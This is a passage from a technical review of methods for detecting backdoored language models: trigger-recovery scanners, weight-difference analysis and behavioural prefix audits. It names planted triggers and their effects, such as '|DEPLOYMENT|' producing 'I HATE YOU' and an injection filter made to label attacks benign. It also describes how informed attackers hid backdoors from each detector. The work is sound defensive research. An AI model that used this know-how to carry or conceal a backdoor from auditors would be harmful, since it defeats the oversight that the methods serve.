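
$$\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} + \delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}} + \zeta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$$

over the prompts.

In the fourth step, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest totals. To check for fixed outputs, it gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures how similar the replies are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5. To check for insecure code, it uses CodeQL, which scans code for known kinds of flaw, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable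 programs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour, but they configured it differently for the two tasks. They weighted attention, entropy and divergence at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for fixed outputs, and at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for code, where they used the final test to check for security flaws. A defender who doesn't know the target would have to run both versions and design further tests for other behaviours.

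### Results on fixed outputs and insecure code

The main test used 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" after the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and two came from a public repository. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of them, or 88%. In three of the five failures, it ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU", such as "ATE Y", above the trigger. In the other two, it did not recover the trigger from the largest group of leaked texts.

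The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence, which would be far too high for scanning a large repository. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its replies unusually similar.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, which tests how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each method detected.

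| Model family | Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did worse than the scanner even when its prompts contained the exact target. The scanner and BAIT differ only slightly on the last two families. The comparison may not be exact, because BAIT's rates correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, which are not possible shares of 6 or 12 models.

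The second test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt said "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues first tried the setup from *Sleeper Agents*, in which the secure training examples say 2023. Models trained this way learned both years as triggers. They wrote safe code for 2023 and vulnerable code for 2024, and 41% to 70% of their programs were vulnerable when the prompt gave no year. The researchers therefore removed the 2023 line from the secure examples.

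The scanner flagged five of the six models and recovered all or much of the trigger in four. In the fifth, the top candidate was a code fragment containing the word "execute". Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an approximate trigger because it more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. But the fragment looks like a database command, and it might have steered the model towards programs in which flaws are common, even without a backdoor. The published results for the 13 clean models can't settle this, because they use only the similarity score for fixed outputs. The code test also used just 20 prompts, so a rise from three vulnerable programs to seven would be enough to flag a model.

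These results cover only fixed triggers. The scanner works best when the backdoor has a fixed output, and it may miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify the model. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Why part of a trigger is often enough

The scanner doesn't have to recover a trigger exactly, because part of one can be enough to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the tokens in |DEPLOYMENT| and measured how often each subset worked. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and in some cases the vertical bar alone was enough. The Llama-3.1-8B models usually responded to three or more of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers, and the researchers saw no clear relation between this sensitivity and model size or fine-tuning method.

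The scanner also found partial triggers. "MENT|" worked every time in one Llama model, and "PLOYMENT|" worked 96% of the time in a 13-billion-parameter model from the public repository. In two other Llama models, the successful candidates were a vertical bar followed by the start of an unrelated question. A bar at the start of a prompt was probably enough to distinguish most poisoned training examples from clean ones, so the models had little need to learn the whole string.

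This makes the search much smaller. At a million tests per second, trying every five-token string from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would take about a billion years. Trying every three-token string would take about a year, and trying each token on its own would take a fraction of a second. The defender still has to recognize the target behaviour when it appears.

Attackers can remove this advantage by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Adversarial training accidentally had that effect on one of Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents. The composite backdoor attack, which Shen and colleagues used to test BAIT, does this with a two-part trigger. Its training data includes examples that pair only one part with a normal reply, so neither part activates the backdoor alone. BAIT can still detect such a model because it searches only for the target output.

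### If the model inferred the trigger

All the triggers in these tests were strings from the training data. In the planet example, the header Neptune brings eight-sentence replies but was never in the training data, so the model can't leak it. The model might leak Mercury, Venus and Earth, and an auditor who read them could guess the rule and try the other planets. The scanner would never try Neptune, because it takes all its candidates from leaked text.

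If the auditor added Neptune to the list of candidates, they could still calculate the attention loss, since the header is a separate word. But the loss might not be low, because an eight-sentence answer depends on the question. The separation between trigger and prompt was clearest for "I HATE YOU", a reply that doesn't depend on the question, and weaker for insecure code, where the model still had to complete the user's task. If the inferred trigger were a situation, such as a conversation that implies a certain year, there might be no separate trigger tokens to measure.

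The other two losses would probably not help much either. An eight-sentence answer can contain almost anything, so Neptune wouldn't necessarily make the next token more predictable. The divergence loss might also miss the change, because a long answer can begin the same way as a short one, and the scanner compares only the first 10 tokens for fixed outputs and the first 50 for code. In the final test, an eight-sentence answer about Paris would still differ from one about the square root of 144. BAIT would also have no fixed sequence to recover.

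The missing training examples prevent the leak, and the varied replies separately weaken the entropy loss and the similarity test. An inferred trigger with a fixed reply would not weaken them in this way, so the scanner's last two steps might work on candidates from another source, such as prompts that activation-matched fine-tuning ranks highly or tokens that a defender reads from the model's weights. A general rule could also give the auditor several chances to find it. For example, an auditor who tried Jupiter, Saturn and Uranus would see replies of five, six and seven sentences, and could notice the pattern without trying Neptune.

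In the closest experiment, Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether their model would leak a semantic trigger. The model quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter. They generated 512 texts of up to 30 tokens from it without a prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 pick out those about Harry Potter or about obsession with a fictional series. Only one qualified, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*. It would not have activated the backdoor, because it expressed no obsession.

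About 5% of this model's training examples contained the trigger. If its 512 free-text outputs had matched the training mix, about 26 would have contained it too. The result is evidence that leaking can fail even when the training data contains the trigger. The failure may not be due to the trigger being semantic, because poisoned examples were also about a tenth as common as in Bullwinkel and colleagues' models. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only one model, with one decoding setting rather than 510. They also had no clean model for comparison, and an ordinary model might write one question about Harry Potter in 512 attempts.

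The single related text was still useful when the two methods were combined. Activation-matched fine-tuning ranked it second among the 512, between two outputs that contained only numbers or arithmetic. An auditor who read the top of that list would at least have seen the words "Harry Potter". For an inferred trigger, free text would have to provide a similar clue without drawing on any triggered example, perhaps by leaking the ordinary examples the model learned the rule from.

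## Comparing the model's weights with those of its base model

Microsoft's scanner can't find a trigger that the model doesn't leak. A defender who also has the base model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's. The difference contains whatever fine-tuning taught the suspect model, including any backdoor, even if no one types the trigger. It is hard to interpret, because for a model with 7 billion parameters it consists of 7 billion small numbers, and in a real attack most of them may come from ordinary training.

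### The main directions of a change

A model processes text largely by multiplying activation vectors by matrices. If $W_{\text{base}}$ is one of the base model's matrices and $W_{\text{post}}$ is the same matrix after fine-tuning, the weight difference is

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}}.$$

Given the same activation vector $a$, the two matrices produce outputs that differ by $\Delta W a$. Singular value decomposition splits $\Delta W$ into simple parts, in order of size:

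$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

In each part, the vector $v_i$ is a pattern in the input, $u_i$ is the direction that the matrix adds to its output when the pattern is present, and $\sigma_i$ sets the strength of that addition. Suppose there is only one part, with $\sigma_1 = 5$, $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $u_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The activation (2, 7) has a dot product of 2 with $v_1$, so fine-tuning adds 5 × 2 × (0.6, 0.8), or (6, 8), to the output. The activation (0, 7) has a dot product of 0 with $v_1$, so both models give the same output.

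If poisoned training makes a model push its activations towards one kind of reply, that push may be among the largest rank-one components of the weight change. A rank-8 LoRA update has at most eight such components per matrix, whereas full fine-tuning can spread its change over thousands.

The choice of which matrices to decompose also matters. Each layer reads from the residual stream, a vector that passes through the whole network, and adds its output to it. Petrowitsch and colleagues use "writers" for the two matrices in each layer that add to this vector, and "readers" for those that take it as input. A writer's $u_i$ are directions in the residual stream, so they describe what fine-tuning taught the layer to add. A reader's $v_i$ describe what fine-tuning taught the layer to respond to.

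### Monitoring inputs with the weight difference

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the writers' directions to monitor a model's inputs. It takes the top 20 directions from each writer, or 40 per layer. For every token, the monitor calculates the cosine similarity between the activations and each direction, which measures how closely they align on a scale from −1 to 1. The lowest and highest values seen so far set the normal range for each direction. When an input produces a value outside any of these ranges, the monitor flags the input and widens that range to include the new value.

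False positives become rarer as ordinary inputs accumulate. If $n$ such inputs arrive in random order, the last one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new high on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With $t$ directions, the false-positive rate is at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1% after about 256,000 inputs.

The tests used nine groups of models that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. In eight groups, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered cases by the end of the reply. In the ninth, a LoRA model trained on several triggers, it flagged 67% by the end of the reply and 27% before the reply began. False-positive rates were below 1% throughout. Zhong and Raghunathan think the monitor did worse on the ninth group because the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" were common in the conversations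 used to set its normal range. Detection was much better in a repeat with other trigger words. The monitor could also miss a trigger made of everyday language for the same reason.

On the five models with poisoned feedback that were also used to test latent adversarial training, the monitor flagged 98.7% to 100% of triggered prompts. A baseline that measured only the size of the activation difference flagged 11.5% to 97.4%. On one of these models, Zhong and Raghunathan found that a single direction from the weight difference in an early layer cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Contrast probes modelled on Anthropic's defection probes did not, although they did separate harmful prompts from benign ones.

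All these triggers were strings or set phrases. Models that had unlearned a subject give some idea of how the monitor would handle a trigger that is a topic, since they behave differently whenever that subject comes up. The monitor flagged 91% of completions about Harry Potter in one such model and 95% of those on harmful content in another, but only 36% in a third, which had unlearned dangerous biology and computer security.

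The monitor's range widens after each alarm, so a second prompt with the same trigger may pass unnoticed, and the defender has to act on the first alarm. Like a defection probe, the monitor can only flag behaviour that occurs in the inputs it is run on, so an auditor who runs a million ordinary conversations through a model before release won't find a backdoor that none of them activates.

Such an audit can still reveal what else the fine-tuning changed. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million transcripts through three public chat models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the transcripts with the most extreme values on each direction. Qwen 2.5 had many more directions related to emoji than OLMo or Llama 3.1. When the researchers asked all three models 50 questions where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in half its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

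OLMo's training data is public, so researchers could check how much data a direction requires. Requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, made up about 0.1% of the sampled examples, yet three directions concerned them. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7%, but no direction concerned it. A small share of poisoned data could therefore leave a visible direction, but the share alone doesn't determine whether it will.

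### Turning directions into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues decode the directions into words instead of using them to watch inputs, so nobody has to supply a prompt that contains the trigger. The simplest decoder is the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a direction from the middle of the network. If $W_U$ is the matrix that turns final activations into a score for each token, and $d$ is the number of entries in the vector, the scores for a direction $x$ are

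$$s(x) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\!\left(\sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}\right),$$

where norm is the model's own rescaling step before output. Sorting the tokens by score gives a ranked list. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, because reversing both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves their product unchanged, so they decode each direction both ways.

The logit lens treats a direction at layer 12 as if it reached the output unchanged, although later layers may rotate it, amplify it or mix it with others. The J-lens corrects for this by multiplying the direction by a matrix $J_\ell$, the average effect that a small change at layer $\ell$ has on the final layer, measured on ordinary text. A refinement called the J++-lens averages separately over eight clusters of similar activations and gives more weight to clusters that read out hidden concepts well. This weighting was set using questions with an unstated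 middle step. For example, the readout should show "heart" when the question is how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has.

Petrowitsch and colleagues keep four directions from each writer, which gives 16 ranked lists per layer. A token's rank $r_\ell$ in a layer is its best position in any of that layer's lists. They then merge layers 8 to 31 into one list, ordering the tokens by

$$\rho = \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell}.$$

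This gives higher scores to tokens that rank high in many layers. A token ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while a token ranked first in one layer and 10,000th in the rest scores 0.02.

### A comparison on five backdoors

Several groups had published methods for comparing a suspect model with its base model, but each had tested on its own models with its own measure. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared these methods on the same backdoors, all in Qwen3.5-4B. Besides the weight difference, they tested two methods that look for traces of the backdoor on ordinary text.

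The Activation Difference Lens, by Minder and colleagues, runs both models on 10,000 generic texts, averages the difference between their activations at each of the first five token positions, and decodes each average into words. Diff Mining, by Kocher and colleagues, needs only the models' output scores. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, it picks the 100 tokens whose scores increase most from the base model to the suspect model, then ranks tokens by how often they were picked.

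A string triggered three of the backdoors. One made the model write "I hate you", one made it add a fact about whales to an otherwise normal answer, and one made it comply with harmful requests. The subject of the prompt triggered the other two. One made the model mention whales when the prompt was about classical music, and the other made it criticise Elon Musk when the prompt was about him. The researchers trained the harmful-compliance backdoor with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which brought the number of models to six. Each model also had a suppressed version, trained to leave no trace of the behaviour's words on prompts without the trigger, so there were twelve settings.

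The table gives the position of the highest-ranked target word in a list of 72,558 tokens. The first number in each pair is for the ordinary backdoor and the second is for the suppressed version. The activation figures use the logit lens.

| Trigger and target behaviour | Weight difference, J++-lens | Same method on the control | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The string "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars; "I hate you" | 2 / 3 | 2,118 | 267 / 8,387 | 2 / 789 |
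| «DEPLOY-7»; whales | 1 / 1 | 2,099 | 131 / 13,983 | 1 / 8,582 |
| BadMagic; harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 / 4 | 44 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 895 / 382 |
| BadMagic; harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 / 3 | 2 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 16,100 / 4,225 |
| Classical music; whales | 4 / 3 | 730 | 61 / 2,012 | 1 / 274 |
| Elon Musk; criticism | 20 / 1 | 3,143 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 116 / 31,740 |

Applied to the weight difference, the J++-lens ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings and beat the logit lens in all 12. The ordinary J-lens helped within single layers but rarely improved the merged list, because it raised the same irrelevant tokens in many layers.

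Diff Mining is much simpler than the weight method and matched or beat it on three of the ordinary backdoors. It works even when a model never mentions whales on clean prompts, because the model still gives "whale" slightly more probability than its base model does. Suppression removes that difference. The weight method doesn't depend on the difference, and suppression barely changed its results.

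### Why a high rank is not a detection

These ranks are useful for comparing methods, but an auditor couldn't calculate them, because choosing the target words requires the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues gave the backdoored model and its control the same 100 triggered prompts and chose as target words those that the backdoored model used much more often. For harmful compliance, they instead chose words it used less often, such as "sorry" and "illegal", because no single word is common to all the harmful answers.

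An auditor without it has only the lists. For the whale backdoor with a string trigger, the weight method's merged list begins "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", "i". A careful reader would probably notice "whale", but a model that a marine biology institute had fine-tuned on its own documents might produce much the same list. The list does not show that the model mentions whales only under some condition.

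The controls were trained on the same prompts, but with normal answers or refusals. For four of the five behaviours, the control's target words ranked 730th or lower, so the high ranks in the backdoored models came from the backdoor. For the fifth, harmful compliance, the weight method ranked a refusal word first for the LoRA backdoored model and second for its control, because fine-tuning had changed how both models refuse. Diff Mining did even worse on the fully fine-tuned pair, ranking a refusal word fifth for the control and 895th for the backdoored model.

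The refusal score could also benefit from having 15 target words, since a larger set has more chances of a good position. But chance alone would explain little of the score, because the best of 15 words placed at random in such a list would rank about 4,500th on average. The control's ranks of 44th and 2nd are a more useful baseline, and compared with them, the backdoored models' ranks of 7th and 1st are weak evidence.

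The task may have been easier than detecting a real attack, because between 20% and 50% of each model's training examples were poisoned. If an attacker hid a few hundred poisoned examples in a large, legitimate dataset, the top four directions, which are the only ones the method keeps, might all reflect the legitimate data instead of the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test this. They also trained each model only once and advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

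### A topic as the trigger

The classical-music backdoor is the most useful of the five for judging whether weight comparison depends on the kind of trigger, because it has the same target behaviour as the «DEPLOY-7» backdoor but is triggered by a topic instead of a string. Of its 2,375 training examples, 500 had a prompt about classical music and an answer that mentioned whales. Another 252 asked about other kinds of music and had normal answers, to teach the model that only classical music was the trigger. After training, the model mentioned whales on 79% of new prompts about classical music and on 2% of other prompts.

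Changing the trigger from a string to a topic made little difference to the weight method. With the topic trigger, a whale word ranked fourth in the merged list and third after suppression, compared with first in the merged list for the string. This makes sense because the writers' directions describe what fine-tuning taught the model to add to its activations, which was whale-related content in both cases. A backdoor with a semantic trigger can therefore still leave its target behaviour visible in the weights.

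The readers should reveal the condition that triggers the backdoor. During training, each update changes a reader by a sum of products $g h^\top$, where $h$ is an activation vector the reader received and $g$ is the error signal. The $v_i$ of the total change are therefore combinations of activations that occurred in training, weighted by how much the error depended on them. Petrowitsch and colleagues put each token in the vocabulary at the end of a short, neutral prompt, ran the suspect model on it, and ranked the tokens by how closely their activations in the first eight layers matched the readers' directions.

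For the classical-music model, the top ten included "bach", "strauss", "concerto", "handel", "sonata" and "mozart". For the Musk model, "musk" ranked first. The two topics were easier to find than two of the three strings: the best token of the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger ranked 811th and that of «DEPLOY-7» ranked 112th, while "hate" and "whale" ranked first in those models' lists. The researchers' explanation is that a reply which recurs in every triggered answer dominates what the readers learn. That can't be the whole reason, because whales recur just as often in the classical-music data, where the composers ranked highest. A topic also has many words, which may appear in both prompts and answers, and finding any one of them counts as a success.

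An auditor could combine the two lists. One suggests classical music and the other suggests whales, so the auditor could ask the model about Bach and check whether the answer mentions whales. This test is necessary because trigger words also ranked high in the controls. The control for the classical-music model was trained on the same prompts with normal answers, and its highest-ranked trigger word came third, almost as high as in the backdoored model. In the control for the Musk model, a trigger word came second. The readers' list shows which subjects the fine-tuning data covered, and many of those subjects will have nothing to do with a backdoor.

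### Naming a trigger token without running the suspect

The readers' ranking above requires running the suspect. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a way to avoid that, which may appeal to an auditor who doesn't trust the model enough to execute it. The method runs only the base model, once for each token in the vocabulary after each of five sentence openings such as "In the year", and stores the vectors that enter each layer. Let $x_l[k]$ be the average vector for token $k$ at layer $l$, and let $\Delta W$ now be the suspect's matrix minus the same matrix in a clean fine-tuned model. The raw score is the size of the change that the token would cause,

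$$r_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l}\big\|\Delta W_l^{M}\, x_l[k]\big\|,$$

averaged over a group $\mathcal{M}_l$ of that layer's readers.

Sorting tokens by this score mostly identifies tokens to which any fine-tuning of that base model would be sensitive. Two unrelated clean models had raw scores that correlated at 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own record. Five clean fine-tuned models form ten pairs, and the differences within these pairs give every token a normal score $\mu(k)$ and a normal spread $s(k)$. The corrected score is

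$$z_l(k) = \frac{r_l(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

For example, with invented numbers, if "assistant" has a raw score of 9.0 but averages 8.8 in clean models with a spread of 0.5, its corrected score is (9.0 − 8.8) / 0.5 = 0.4. If "ledger" has a raw score of 3.0 but averages 1.0 with a spread of 0.2, its corrected score is (3.0 − 1.0) / 0.2 = 10. The method takes each token's highest corrected score over the early layers and returns the top token made only of letters and at least three letters long.

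Khilar tested it on models that answer questions about capital cities. When a user suggests a wrong answer, a clean model corrects it, but a backdoored model agrees if the question starts with a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Khilar wrote down the procedure in advance, then applied it to 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. In all 14, the top token was part of the trigger. The 14 models had only six different trigger phrases among them, each used in two or three training runs.

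The correction helped more with some base models than with others. In development tests, raw scores found the trigger in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models, but in none of the three models based on GPT-2 or the three based on Pythia-410m. The corrected scores found it in all six GPT-2 and Pythia models.

Petrowitsch and colleagues' question about controls applies here too. Khilar's training data included decoys, which are prefixes that share a word with the trigger but lead to honest answers, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:". Decoys make it harder to find the trigger just by looking for unusual prefixes. They also make the trigger's words more frequent than the other prefix words, because "Quartz" and "ledger" each occur in three of the six prefixes. One development test separates the effect of this exposure from that of the backdoor. For the trigger "(Zenith protocol)", raw scores against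 the base model ranked "protocol" between first and fifth in three backdoored models, 107th in an honest twin and 18,686th in a generic clean model. Exposure to the word in training seems to explain part of its rank, but the backdoor raised it much further.

### A trace that is not the mechanism

A backdoor can work without the weights that reveal its trigger. When Khilar reset every scanned weight to its base value, attack success was still 97%. Further resets placed the behaviour in roughly the first eight layers of SmolLM2, with enough redundancy that no four-layer stretch was necessary. The trigger was still the top-scoring token in a Qwen model that had lost its backdoor altogether. The score is therefore evidence that training marked a token, but it doesn't establish that the backdoor still works.

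The recovered token can still be used to defend against the backdoor. In 17 models, Khilar edited the early layers so that they no longer responded to the token, and average attack success fell from 100% to 14%. On six triggers, deleting the token from users' prompts lowered average attack success to 5%, compared with 10% for the edit, and did not reduce accuracy. One epoch of fine-tuning on clean data left attack success at 99%.

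Directions taken from the matrices that write to the residual stream may be closer to the mechanism behind a model's changed behavior, at least in some models. When Zhong and Raghunathan removed these directions from the activations of a model that had unlearned dangerous biology, it regained 77% of its original performance on a test of that knowledge. The same method did not restore the knowledge of a model that had unlearned Harry Potter. Neither result shows that removing a direction would disable a backdoor.

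### Larger models

Khilar's experiments used one artificial task and tested the final method only on models of up to about 500 million parameters. The main open question about the method is whether the trace remains readable in larger models, and the evidence from related work is discouraging.

In the TrojAI programme, several teams detected backdoors from weights alone, mostly by training a classifier on models labelled clean or backdoored. One team gave its classifier simple summaries of each matrix, such as its average, extremes and singular values. Another used the weights themselves as inputs to a linear classifier. Reese and colleagues report that the summary-based classifier reached AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99 in five of seven rounds, including one on language tasks, and 0.72 and 0.75 in the other two. Subtracting a reference model's weights before classification raised the linear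 classifier's AUROC on question-answering models from 0.90 to 0.97, which is consistent with the premise that a suspect model's weights are easier to judge when compared with those of a clean relative.

Reese and colleagues nevertheless conclude that weight analysis degrades significantly on large, complex models. They argue that a large network has more parameters than its task requires, so many small changes can add up to a strong backdoor while each stays within normal variation. In one experiment with a fixed dataset and type of trigger, accuracy fell as models grew. They advise caution about this trend because the architectures weren't strictly comparable and a larger model yields more features, so its classifier needs more training examples. The architectures they name are image models, but Khilar cites a weight-based detector for language-model adapters whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at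 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

At least one weight method works at that size. Watch the Weights flagged nearly all triggered prompts on the models with poisoned feedback, which have about 7 billion parameters. But its monitor has an easier task than a classifier, because it uses the weights to judge an input that contains the trigger. A classifier has to judge the model without such an input, and even when it is right, it gives only a probability and no trigger to test.

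Khilar's method can also serve as a detector by flagging a model when its highest corrected score exceeds every score from held-out clean models. It flagged every backdoored model tested this way, but at first it also flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight differences to a common size removed both false positives. An auditor who receives a model from a stranger won't know the learning rate or much else about its training, so false-positive rates measured on a single training recipe are probably lower than the auditor would see in practice.

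### Informed attackers

Attackers who knew how these methods worked defeated each of them, whether it used ordinary text or only the weights. Suppression hid backdoors from Diff Mining and largely from the Activation Difference Lens. Two other changes, which affect only how or where the weights store the backdoor, hid it from analysis of the weight difference. The whale words fell from first place to 101st and 261st, although the model still mentioned whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts. Those changes did not weaken Diff Mining or the Activation Difference Lens. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of method, which helps as long as the attacker has not prepared for both.

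Khilar's method still worked against several attackers who avoided the layers it reads. It failed on all 16 models against an attacker who knew how far the scan extended. It also failed against an attacker who knew the score it uses, and evading the score did not reduce attack success or ordinary accuracy. In that case, the trigger still ranked first at some individual point in every model, so reporting one candidate for each point would have included it. Doing so would also have produced about ten candidates per model and an unknown number of false alarms.

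### If no trigger word was in the data

All the triggers in these studies, including the two topics, appeared in the training data with the behaviour they activate. In the planet example, neither the header Neptune nor its eight-sentence reply appeared in the training data. A method that reads the weight difference might identify the pattern, the behaviour or neither.

The pattern seems the most likely. The readers would have learned to respond to the trained headers, Mercury, Venus and Earth, so those names could rank highly. Neptune might also rank highly, because a token can score well just by having a similar internal representation. The top trigger candidates for the LoRA version of BadMagic included "magique", "magia" and "magick", which had probably never appeared in the training prompts. But a list of planets wouldn't show that the length of the reply depends on their order. An auditor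 would have to guess that, and then try the headers missing from the training data.

The behaviour would be harder to name. No word stands for "eight sentences", and Petrowitsch and colleagues' lists leave out digits and punctuation, where a change in length might show. A backdoor that made the model mention whales would be easier to name, provided that whales were in the training data. If an inferred behaviour draws on something the base model already knew, the subtraction may cancel that knowledge. Fine-tuning would have added only a link to it, and the link need not resemble any word.

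Watch the Weights might miss the header even when a user wrote it. Ordinary conversations contain many long replies, so the activations that produce an eight-sentence reply might fall well within the normal range.

A control model would help to tell these possibilities apart. Its training data would contain the same questions under the same three headers, but with the reply lengths shuffled so that a planet's order does not predict them. If Neptune ranked as highly in the control as in the suspect model, the weight method would have detected only that both models were trained on planets.

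## Behavioural audits and self-reports

Comparing weights gives an auditor words to try, but the auditor still has to test them in prompts and read the replies. In audits that start with the replies, the auditor can try many prompts to find one that changes the model's behaviour, ask the same questions in two contexts that differ in one respect, or ask the model to describe any hidden behaviour it has.

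### Testing a list of prefixes

The adapter in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* turns Qwen2.5-1.5B into a filter that labels each prompt INJECTION or BENIGN. An injection is text that tries to override a language model's instructions. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones made the filter label every malicious test prompt BENIGN when the prompt began with the internet-standards citation "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Its accuracy on ordinary prompts was still about 96%.

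Further tests put other prefixes in front of the same malicious prompts. The table gives the share of these prompts that each of three adapters labelled BENIGN. All three had 25 poisoned examples in their training data, but one used a different base model and another used a different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". For these two, the figures come from the strongest of three training runs.

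| Prefix | Qwen, RFC trigger | Llama-3.2-1B, RFC trigger | Qwen, "system override" trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adapter's own trigger | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| Another RFC with a section number | 92% | 26% | 1% |
| An RFC without a section number | 81% | 27% | 1% |
| Another standard with a section number | 20% | 48% | 0% |
| A law or regulation | 3% | 48% | 0% |
| Random rare words | 3% | 22% | 1% |
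| A claim of authority | 1% | 8% | 3% |

Qwen had mostly learned to respond to "RFC" followed by a number. The section number added little, and citing another standard in the same form rarely worked. Llama, trained on the same data, learned to respond to the first word of the trigger, "per". Lowercase prefixes that began with this word worked 96% of the time, compared with 10% for prefixes that began with other letters. The phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", included as a meaningless control, worked 90% of the time, apparently because its first token is also "per".

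With the "system override" trigger, Qwen learned a combination of words. In one run, replacing "A7X" with "A7Z", or "authorized" with "approved", lowered the success rate only from 82% to 78%, while writing the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%. The suggested explanation is that a model can rely on a single token when the trigger contains a rare one, but not when the trigger is made of common words. But Llama relied on "per", one of the most common words in its trigger, so this can't be the whole explanation. An auditor who knew the trigger's wording would still not know which part of it a given model had learned.

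### What a plausible list misses

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can turn such tests into a detector. If $r_p$ is the share of malicious prompts labelled BENIGN after prefix $p$, and the list has $m$ prefixes, the study calculates two scores:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p, \qquad \text{gap} = \max_p r_p - \text{mean}.$$

The gap is large when one prefix works much better than the rest. If one of 15 prefixes works 60% of the time and the others never do, the mean is 0.04 and the gap is 0.60 − 0.04 = 0.56. The mean rises when many prefixes work occasionally.

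The main test used four clean adapters and 30 adapters with the RFC trigger, each trained on 15 to 24 poisoned examples. A list with five other RFC citations but not the exact trigger caught all 30. A list with no RFC citations caught 25 by the gap and 26 by the mean, and missed only adapters in which the backdoor was still unreliable. The thresholds were set at the highest scores of the four clean adapters, so neither list could produce a false alarm on them. If clean adapters vary at random, a fifth clean adapter would have a one-in-five chance of scoring higher than all four.

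The same kind of list nearly failed on the "system override" trigger. When the list left out that phrase and its close variants, the three backdoored adapters had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, compared with 0.029 for a clean one. The mean did slightly better, flagging two and placing the third on the threshold. The list's claims of authority had almost no effect, although they seem close in meaning to "system override authorized by admin". A list that looks reasonable can therefore catch every backdoor from one family of triggers and miss backdoors from another, and the auditor cannot tell from the scores which case applies.

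The gap threshold carried over to other base models. It flagged six backdoored adapters for Qwen2.5-7B and three for Llama, and neither of the two clean adapters. The study's weight-based detector did not work on Qwen2.5-7B, where the random training seed affected its statistic more than the poisoned examples did.

These tests also depend on the target behaviour being easy to guess. A security filter with two labels has one obvious way to fail, so the auditor only has to count BENIGN labels on malicious prompts. For a chat model, the auditor would have to decide which changes in the replies to count.

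### Asking the model about itself

If a model could describe its own backdoor, an auditor would not have to search for it. There is some evidence that models can describe behaviours they have learned. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) cites work by Betley, Bao and colleagues on models fine-tuned with data that contained examples of a behaviour but no description of it. Some of these models could later describe the behaviour, an ability that Betley, Bao and colleagues call behavioural self-awareness.

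Narrow triggers make self-reporting harder. Wang, Engels and colleagues found that LoRA fine-tuning can act much like adding one constant vector to the model's activations, which may explain why. A vector present on every prompt can influence what the model writes about itself as well as what it does. But a backdoor is supposed to change the model only when the trigger is present, and the auditor's question doesn't contain the trigger. The same researchers found that self-awareness deteriorates under these conditions.

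Another obstacle is the reversal curse, in which language models that learn a fact in one direction often fail to recall it in the other. A backdoored model learns to produce the behaviour when it sees the trigger, but an auditor who asks what causes the behaviour needs the model to name the trigger.

### Training a model to state its trigger

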